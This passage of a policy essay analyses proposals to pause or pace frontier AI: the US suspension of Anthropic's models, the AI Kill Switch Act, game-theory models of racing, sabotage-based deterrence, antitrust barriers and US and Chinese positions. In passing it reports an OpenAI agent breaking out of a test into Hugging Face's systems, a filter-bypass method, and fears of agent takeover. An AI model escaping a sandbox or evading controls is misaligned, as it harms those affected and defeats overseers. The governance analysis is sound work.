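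*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested several weaker models, and each could reproduce the exploit code. One was Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company outside Lutnick's authority. If those tests were sound, the suspension did little to keep this ability from foreign intelligence services. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

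The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. In the letter allowing this, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan's *US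 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Once the company was ordered to pull it and faced penalties, it complied within hours, although it publicly disagreed with the decision. It was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which gave it a reason to avoid a long fight.

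The government had more power in practice than it clearly had in law. Lutnick relied on export law, which allows the department to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. The head of the bureau that administers those rules told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). But the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly notes that a customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the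 controls ended.

The case shows that a government can remove a hosted model worldwide in an evening if the developer is under its jurisdiction and obeys. Customers in other countries had no say, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. But the order went no further than withdrawal. Anthropic kept the weights, nobody had to prove that any copy had been deleted, and the licence rule did not stop the company's American employees from using the models. If the same letter had gone to the developer of an open-weight model, copies that people had already downloaded would have kept working.

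### A legal off switch

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a permanent power of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself and could appeal, but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

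The bill allows for the limits on deletion by requiring a company to preserve the weights during a shutdown. Officials would verify compliance through audits, operating data and inspections. These are reasonable ways to confirm that a service has stopped, but they would not rule out copies elsewhere.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only companies that sell access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a newly released model such as Fable 5 would not be covered, though the department could change the definitions by rule. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)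 points out that the model involved was unreleased and that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so the law might not have applied to the case that prompted it. In late November the bill was still in committee.

Critics doubt that such a power would work in an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. The Fable order suggests that he is too pessimistic about speed, at least when a company cooperates. It supports his concern about misuse more, because officials acted on disputed evidence and without a published standard. The bill would at least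 define the incidents that justify an order and let a court review it.

### The cost of switching off

The Fable suspension was less disruptive than a general shutdown would be. Customers had had access to the model for only three days and could still use Anthropic's older models and competitors' models. Even so, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on frontier models, including in health care, defence and critical infrastructure.

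Liminal Capital, an investment firm, estimated that AI was contributing about $1.26 trillion a year to the economy at the end of 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #173* (2026). That is about $3.5 billion a day. The figure is very uncertain and a poor measure of what a sudden shutdown would cost. Returning to older methods would reduce the loss for some tasks, but a hospital or power company that had dismissed the staff who knew those methods could lose far more than AI had been saving it. The cost of a shutdown rises as organisations give AI more of their work, even if the models never improve.

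Most proposals therefore leave existing models running. This preserves the benefits that voters and companies already have, and inspectors don't have to find every small cluster. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the term "off-switch" before Canadian members of parliament to mean the ability to stop pushing the frontier forward and to verify that others had stopped too. He said this need not shut down all AI development.

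If the permitted models stayed in use during a long pause, more of the economy would come to depend on them, so withdrawing one that later proved dangerous would be more disruptive. The Kill Switch bill would have officials consider requiring companies to be able to move essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That would make a withdrawal less disruptive, unless the earlier version had the same fault.

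## Competition between companies and between states

People who argue that rivals will not restrain themselves usually appeal to the prisoner's dilemma. In it, each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. AI development has that structure only if the players think the danger is small enough.

### Two versions of the same game

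*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, contains a simple model that can produce either result. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets a payoff of 0. If either races, someone builds superintelligence and may lose control of it, which would be a disaster for both. A winner that keeps control gains as much as its rival loses. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

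Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −40. One state's average payoffs are then:

| Chance of losing control | This state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pause | 0 | −13 |
| 10% | Race | 5 | −4 |
| 30% | Pause | 0 | −19 |
| 30% | Race | −5 | −12 |

At 10%, each state does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race and get −4 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a state does better to race if its rival races and to pause if its rival pauses, which makes the game an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

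The game changes type when the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the size of the disaster. With the values used here, that threshold is 20%. Hunter Ash, a critic of pausing whom the essay quotes, says the chance would have to be "well north of 50%". That is true only for a state that considers the disaster no larger than the gain from winning. If it considers the disaster nine times as large as the gain, the threshold is 10%.

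A state also needs some confidence that its rival will pause. At 21% danger, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 94% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 58% at 30% danger and to 25% at 50% danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* that inspections need not be perfect, because the worse a race would be for both sides, the less certainty each needs.

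Inspections could sustain a pause even in the prisoner's dilemma if they exposed cheating early enough for the other side to start racing too. At 10% danger, the cheater would then get −4 instead of 5, so cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in time was below 56%. A cheater with a head start would do somewhat better.

This assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. If they disagree, the lower estimate determines the outcome. For example, if one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 30%, the less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one then races too, because its outcome is −12 if it races and −19 if it doesn't.

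Whether states pause also depends on the size of the lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing, which in their model means taking a slower route that can still win, carries none. In a winner-takes-all race, they value a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. Under their formulas, a joint pause between two equal states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires is stable once C exceeds 1.6. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of races on equal terms, it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C exceeds 3.6.

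### Whether a decisive lead would end the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause would fail however dangerous superintelligence was. States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again, and cheating would trade years of cooperation for one immediate gain. Under the Folk Theorem of game theory, this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end. According to the essay, superintelligence would end these repeated dealings, because beyond some level of capability the leader would improve faster than anyone could follow. The others would give up, and nobody could punish a state that had cheated.

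The essay states the theorem too strictly by requiring some chance that the game lasts forever. Players can cooperate in a game that has a 1% chance of ending in every round, even though it is certain to end eventually. A more serious problem, which the essay raises in a footnote, is that a player who cheats in the AI race deliberately ends the game and wins by doing so.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, put an ending of this kind into their model. Two countries repeatedly choose careful or accelerated development until one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most tasks. If each country fixes its strategy in advance, mutual care is stable when

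((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G − H

where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, A and B are the values of coming first and second, and x is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. The shared cost of a rushed AGI is c. G is what a country earns in each round before AGI if both are careful, and H is what it earns if it alone accelerates.

If the expression in square brackets equals 2 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, care has to earn about 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50%, it has to earn 2 more. Care may well earn less, because stronger models usually sell better. But if the countries can respond to each other's cheating and AGI is remote enough, mutual care only has to yield more than mutual acceleration. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI approaches, which favours starting a pause early. A pause would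 also make AGI less likely to arrive in any given round.

It is uncertain whether a decisive lead is possible. Katzke and Futerman think it would take a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The new AI would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. So far, followers have stayed within months of the frontier, but this is weak evidence against a permanent lead, because they have had a leader to copy and no existing model is close to the capability such a lead would require.

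The same assumptions also imply that racing is more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat the state that built it if it escaped control, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time for testing. Anyone who values winning more for this reason should also consider disaster more likely and more harmful. Even so, Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state goes ahead. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds, and it would stop only if the chance of China building one fell below 10%.

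*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* says that outsiders can't tell forbidden research from ordinary or safety research until it succeeds, so a company or state might break a pause undetected. This is less convincing for large training runs, which would be very hard to hide until better methods had made them much smaller. The author replies to a commenter that capability matters, not compute, and that a breakthrough in methods might need far less hardware. No inspection scheme can rule out such a breakthrough.

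The last step uses minimax regret, a rule for decisions under uncertainty. For each option, a state works out the largest regret, meaning how much worse it could do than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option where this is smallest. The essay applies the rule to the choice between permanent subordination and a finite penalty and concludes that a state should cheat, but as the commenter objected, this leaves out the disaster that successful cheating might cause. With the numbers in the table, the rule favours racing at 30% danger, because the largest regret is 5 for racing and 7 for pausing. Above 33%, it favours pausing. It also favours pausing if nobody can estimate the danger, because the largest regret is then 40 for racing and 10 for pausing.

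In reply, the author concedes that winning might be a gamble, but fears that a pause would favour the most reckless. This is a real difficulty because the government most likely to cheat is the one least afraid of the result. Inspections and penalties therefore have to be strong enough to deter that government.

### Sabotage in place of trust

A state that cannot trust its rival might threaten it instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and because every state expected this, none would try. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

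*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past sabotage of nuclear programmes, including the Allied campaign against Nazi Germany's programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. None of these was mutual. Mutual deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other's programme was doing and could damage it.

Detecting when a rival's AI project warrants an attack is the harder part. Hendrycks has suggested attacking when AI research becomes fully automated, and expects the step from there to superintelligence to take months. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this step might be faster, and that AI takes over research gradually, so no single moment would clearly justify an attack. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate how far AI had accelerated the company's research, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally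 know less. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to a saved version. In the war games that MIRI describes, covert sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

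*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that capable states would probably threaten such projects anyway, so the task is to make the threats stable. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of chips. A very large data centre is easy to see and cannot move, so threats look more workable for enforcing a limit on training runs than for stopping automated research. Threats used to enforce such a limit would support a pause instead of replacing it, but they would still carry the risk of war.

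A government could also protect itself without relying on promises or threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to build resilience and defences against AI-enabled attack, however fast AI progresses.

### Companies under one government

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). This is the preference of a player in an assurance game, who will cooperate if confident that the others will too, but American law makes it hard for developers to give each other that assurance.

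The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and a joint pause is an agreement not to develop products. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a joint pause effective all increase the risk, because they are evidence of an agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that price competition among them would endanger the public.

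A court might treat AI differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned AI companies against unlawful collaboration in April 2026. The companies do cooperate a little. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information about distillation. According to Just Security, an online law journal, antitrust fears have prevented a fuller joint effort, even though each company would benefit from protecting its models.

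Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for market dominance ahead of share offerings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A company that paused alone just before selling shares would be asking investors to pay for delayed growth.

A law that bound every company would ease both problems. Felstead notes that companies obeying a statute are not conspiring, and investors could not expect one company to race while its competitors had to stop. In the table, a penalty worth more than 5 would remove the gain from racing while a rival paused. Companies would still disagree about the terms, since a pause protects the leader and takes away a laggard's chance to overtake it.

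AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four rules that the American government could impose:

| Option | Requirement | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all compute to serve outside customers | Companies could prepare training data beforehand, and staff could still make inference more efficient |
| Minimum shares of compute | For example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Customers could send back useful training data, and safety research can also improve capabilities |
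| Older AI for research | Use only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of catastrophe below a level set by government, such as 1% a month | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure from companies and officials |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest rule and move to more demanding ones, using either the second or the third. It thinks the government could impose some form of pacing almost immediately. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how companies used their chips, and whistleblowers would provide a further check.

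The publication requirement in the second option addresses the difficulty regulators would have in telling safety research from work that makes models stronger. If a company had to publish its results and most of its code, it would pay the full cost of any advance but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have less reason to disguise such work as safety research. Too much openness could lead a company to keep its best methods out of the experiments. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% of compute and raising the share if the rule works.

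The remaining 5% of compute could go to developing stronger models, so this option slows progress without stopping it. By Tadepalli's formula, a company with the same research labour but a fifth of its former research compute would still improve its software about half as fast. The rule on older AI would matter most when AI was rapidly speeding up research, because researchers could only use models at least nine months old.

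The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit ideal because it would reward companies for choosing safer designs as well as for going slowly. The example limit of 1% a month assumes that there are three leading companies and that the rule cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. For comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The project defends its looser limit for AI as one the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

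### What the United States could do alone

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, while Finke assumes seven. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted development, leaving it little new to copy. This estimate is a judgement, but it falls within the range that compute and capability trends suggest.

The United States could not pause for the whole year if it wanted to stay ahead of China. A training run like Astra's probably takes four to six months, so American companies would have to start the next one six to eight months into the pause to finish it by the time China caught up. They would have to start even earlier to leave time for post-training and safety tests. The government would also need to know how good China's unreleased models were, or it might end the pause too late.

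Pacing would use up the lead more slowly and might even help preserve it. American laboratories cannot yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so a dangerous new model could reach China soon after they trained it. The AI Futures Project argues that if the laboratories spent the extra time on security, the United States might have a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrived. The United States could also speed up again if China was about to overtake it.

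No leading country has stopped frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence of whether China would follow. The AI Futures Project thinks it might, because China also wants AI to be safe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a laggard can gain most by racing when the leader stops. Chinese developers' own advances in post-training also suggest that they would eventually overtake a leader that stopped for much longer than a year.

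A short American pause could still influence China. The United States would be giving something up, so the pause would be better evidence than a speech that it took the danger seriously. If the Chinese government shared the concern, it would have more reason to trust a joint pause, but if it did not, it would see a chance to gain ground. Setting an end date and conditions for restarting would limit what the United States could lose.

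An agreement with China could last for years instead of months, but each side would have to show the other enough to prove it was complying. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to create trust can also reveal military secrets. Agreements work best when the economy does not depend on the forbidden activity and inspectors can easily distinguish it from civilian work.

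Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, but AI in general would not. A limit on large training runs falls in between, because the sites are easy to spot but the same chips may serve both companies and armies. Governments could reduce the problem by running military models in separate buildings closed to inspectors. Those buildings would have to be too small for a forbidden training run, or governments could use them to cheat.

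### Countries outside an agreement

Countries that did not sign a pause agreement would have the most to gain if everyone else stopped. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder to sustain as the number of capable competitors grows. There would be few at first, because most countries lack the chips for a frontier training run, but the number would grow as compute requirements fall.

Threats are more credible against a small state outside an agreement than between superpowers, because the small state has fewer means to retaliate. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote that states in an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat would be much harder to use against a country that has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

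A country outside an agreement could also cause members to leave it. Finke assumes an agreement between NATO countries and China in which members have no technical means of switching off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. If an outside country gained a realistic chance of overtaking them, a member might claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which international law recognises as a ground for withdrawal in some cases. The members would therefore need to stop the outside country's project early enough that none of them felt forced to restart its own.

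## Political will in the United States, China and elsewhere

The heads of several leading American AI companies said in 2026 that AI development should slow down, but neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed. Few of those calling for restraint wanted to pause development, and more wanted to pace it. The least controversial request was for tools that would make a later slowdown possible, such as ways to verify how another country uses its chips.

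| Person or group | Wants | Rejects or does not request |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A law that slows progress | A pause |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress, with or without a law | A stop |
| Signatories of the July letter | Tools for a possible later slowdown | A slowdown now |
| President Trump | Fast development with voluntary audits | A slowdown or international regulation |
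| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A pause until federal rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Pacing alone |
| Chinese government | Human control of AI, and talks with Washington | Amodei's proposal |

### What the companies and their staff asked for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats the report as a call for a pause, but in the passage it quotes, Anthropic asks only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic thought that one laboratory stopping would achieve much less than a verified stop by laboratories in several countries, which would have to include the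 United States and China. OpenAI was less alarmed that week. It saw only early signs of self-improvement and wanted elected governments to set the pace.

Staff at the frontier companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) to more than 1,200 on the second (Nolan) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, and said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (statement reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier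 Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The letter does not say when a slowdown should begin or what it should cover. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional slowdown, in which government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. IFP also recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a fully verifiable data centre and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre. Lack of money is a poor reason not to prepare, since four American companies are together spending more than 8,000 times that amount on capital projects in 2026.

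Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and written that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Amodei's own reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety work.

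He described several agreements that rival governments might reach. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists them from the most feasible to the least:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities before release, possibly under a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. Full pacing or a pause, with a substantial limit on the overall rate of development.

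Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. He said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

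On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He outlined a law with five elements instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them as risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, evaluators inside each company, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested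 using it to track the pace of progress.

Waiting 60 to 90 days would limit the number of steps to four to six a year, but not their size. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called such waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might only give risky development official approval. Zvi argues more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's aim of setting a safety example from the front of the race pushes its competitors to race too, and he considers the example itself "woefully inadequate".

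### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering three days before it published its June report. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), and Amodei's legislative plan followed 11 days later. Critics conclude that warnings about AI also advertise it, and that the proposed rules would protect the leading companies.

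The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains how that protection could work. Large companies can afford audits and reports whose cost might ruin a new competitor. The article also objects to the choice of evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in June of trying to suppress cheaper open-source models. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, also opposes letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an exemption from antitrust law.

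The usual answer is that a self-interested warning can still be true. Anyone can check that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's findings about Anthropic's research are harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, so METR's connections to the company matter more in that case.

Some of those giving the warnings have also accepted costs. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and that Coxon pledged to donate his Anthropic shares. President Trump, making the opposite complaint to Sacks's, asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Audits and licences could well favour a large company. A pause, however, would take away the stronger models that investors expected when they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, even though it would protect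 the company's lead. Self-interest therefore explains Amodei's support for regulation and his opposition to a pause better than it would explain support for a pause.

Anthropic's lobbying hurts its case more than the timing of its share offering does. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the November essay but noted that the company had supported only one federal bill. That draft, from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. The Next Web reported that Anthropic considered the wording on state laws imprecise and would rewrite it. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills. Anthropic's conduct once the new Congress meets will be better evidence than Amodei's promise or Bullock's prediction.

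### President Trump and Congress

Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. He argued that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

Trump has since changed his position on safeguards, but not on the speed of development. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. None of these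 promises limits how fast they may train stronger models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the promises into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In November Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that "we have to watch it".

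Members of Congress have asked for much more. The bills and demands of 2026 range from audits to a ban:

| Proposal | Main provision | Effect on training stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Audits, and power to restrict a company that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Could stop one company |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies must be able to shut down their models | None |
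| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Pause until comprehensive federal rules exist |
| Demand by Representative Ro Khanna | Ban on AI that improves itself, and criminal liability for developers | Would stop one route to stronger models |

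Going beyond training, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to remove GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. A ban based on that definition would still need a compute threshold or some other rule that regulators could check before training. Sanders has also joined Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in proposing a halt to new AI data centres. Companies could still train stronger models in the data centres they already have, so the halt would not amount to a pause. IFP fears such broad bans, which would also deprive people of computing power for other purposes.

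The congressional elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants a slowdown. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he expects Democrats to hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin does not think such a majority exists for a serious slowdown.

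He sees more room for measures that Republicans already like. For example, Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they had secured their existing weights against Chinese theft. Politicians could defend this conditional halt as a way to beat China. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto, and question company staff under oath.

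Supporters of a pause could instead wait for a new president in January 2029, but by then better training methods would let smaller operations violate a pause, and these would be harder to find.

### Chinese suspicion and the talks with Washington

A Chinese government spokesperson called Amodei's September proposal unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* accused him of wanting to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The plan asks China to cooperate on safety but would also keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, so Beijing has grounds to suspect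 that it is being asked to stay behind.

The researchers at Fudan University add that Anthropic works closely with American security agencies. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They also doubt that a pause could work. They argue that AI would advance by several generations while governments negotiated, and that no agreement could cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The delay is a serious objection, and a reason to prepare inspections before anyone agrees to a pause. The number of developers is a weaker one, since hardly any of them have the chips for a frontier training run.

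There is some official concern in China about the danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said no outlet of comparable authority in China had used stronger language about the subject. The essay is evidence that the party allows, and perhaps wants, discussion of the worst outcomes, but it does not commit the government to slowing down.

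China and the United States have begun modest talks on AI. Xi told Trump in Washington in September that their countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two countries set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump said afterwards that the United States would not slow AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

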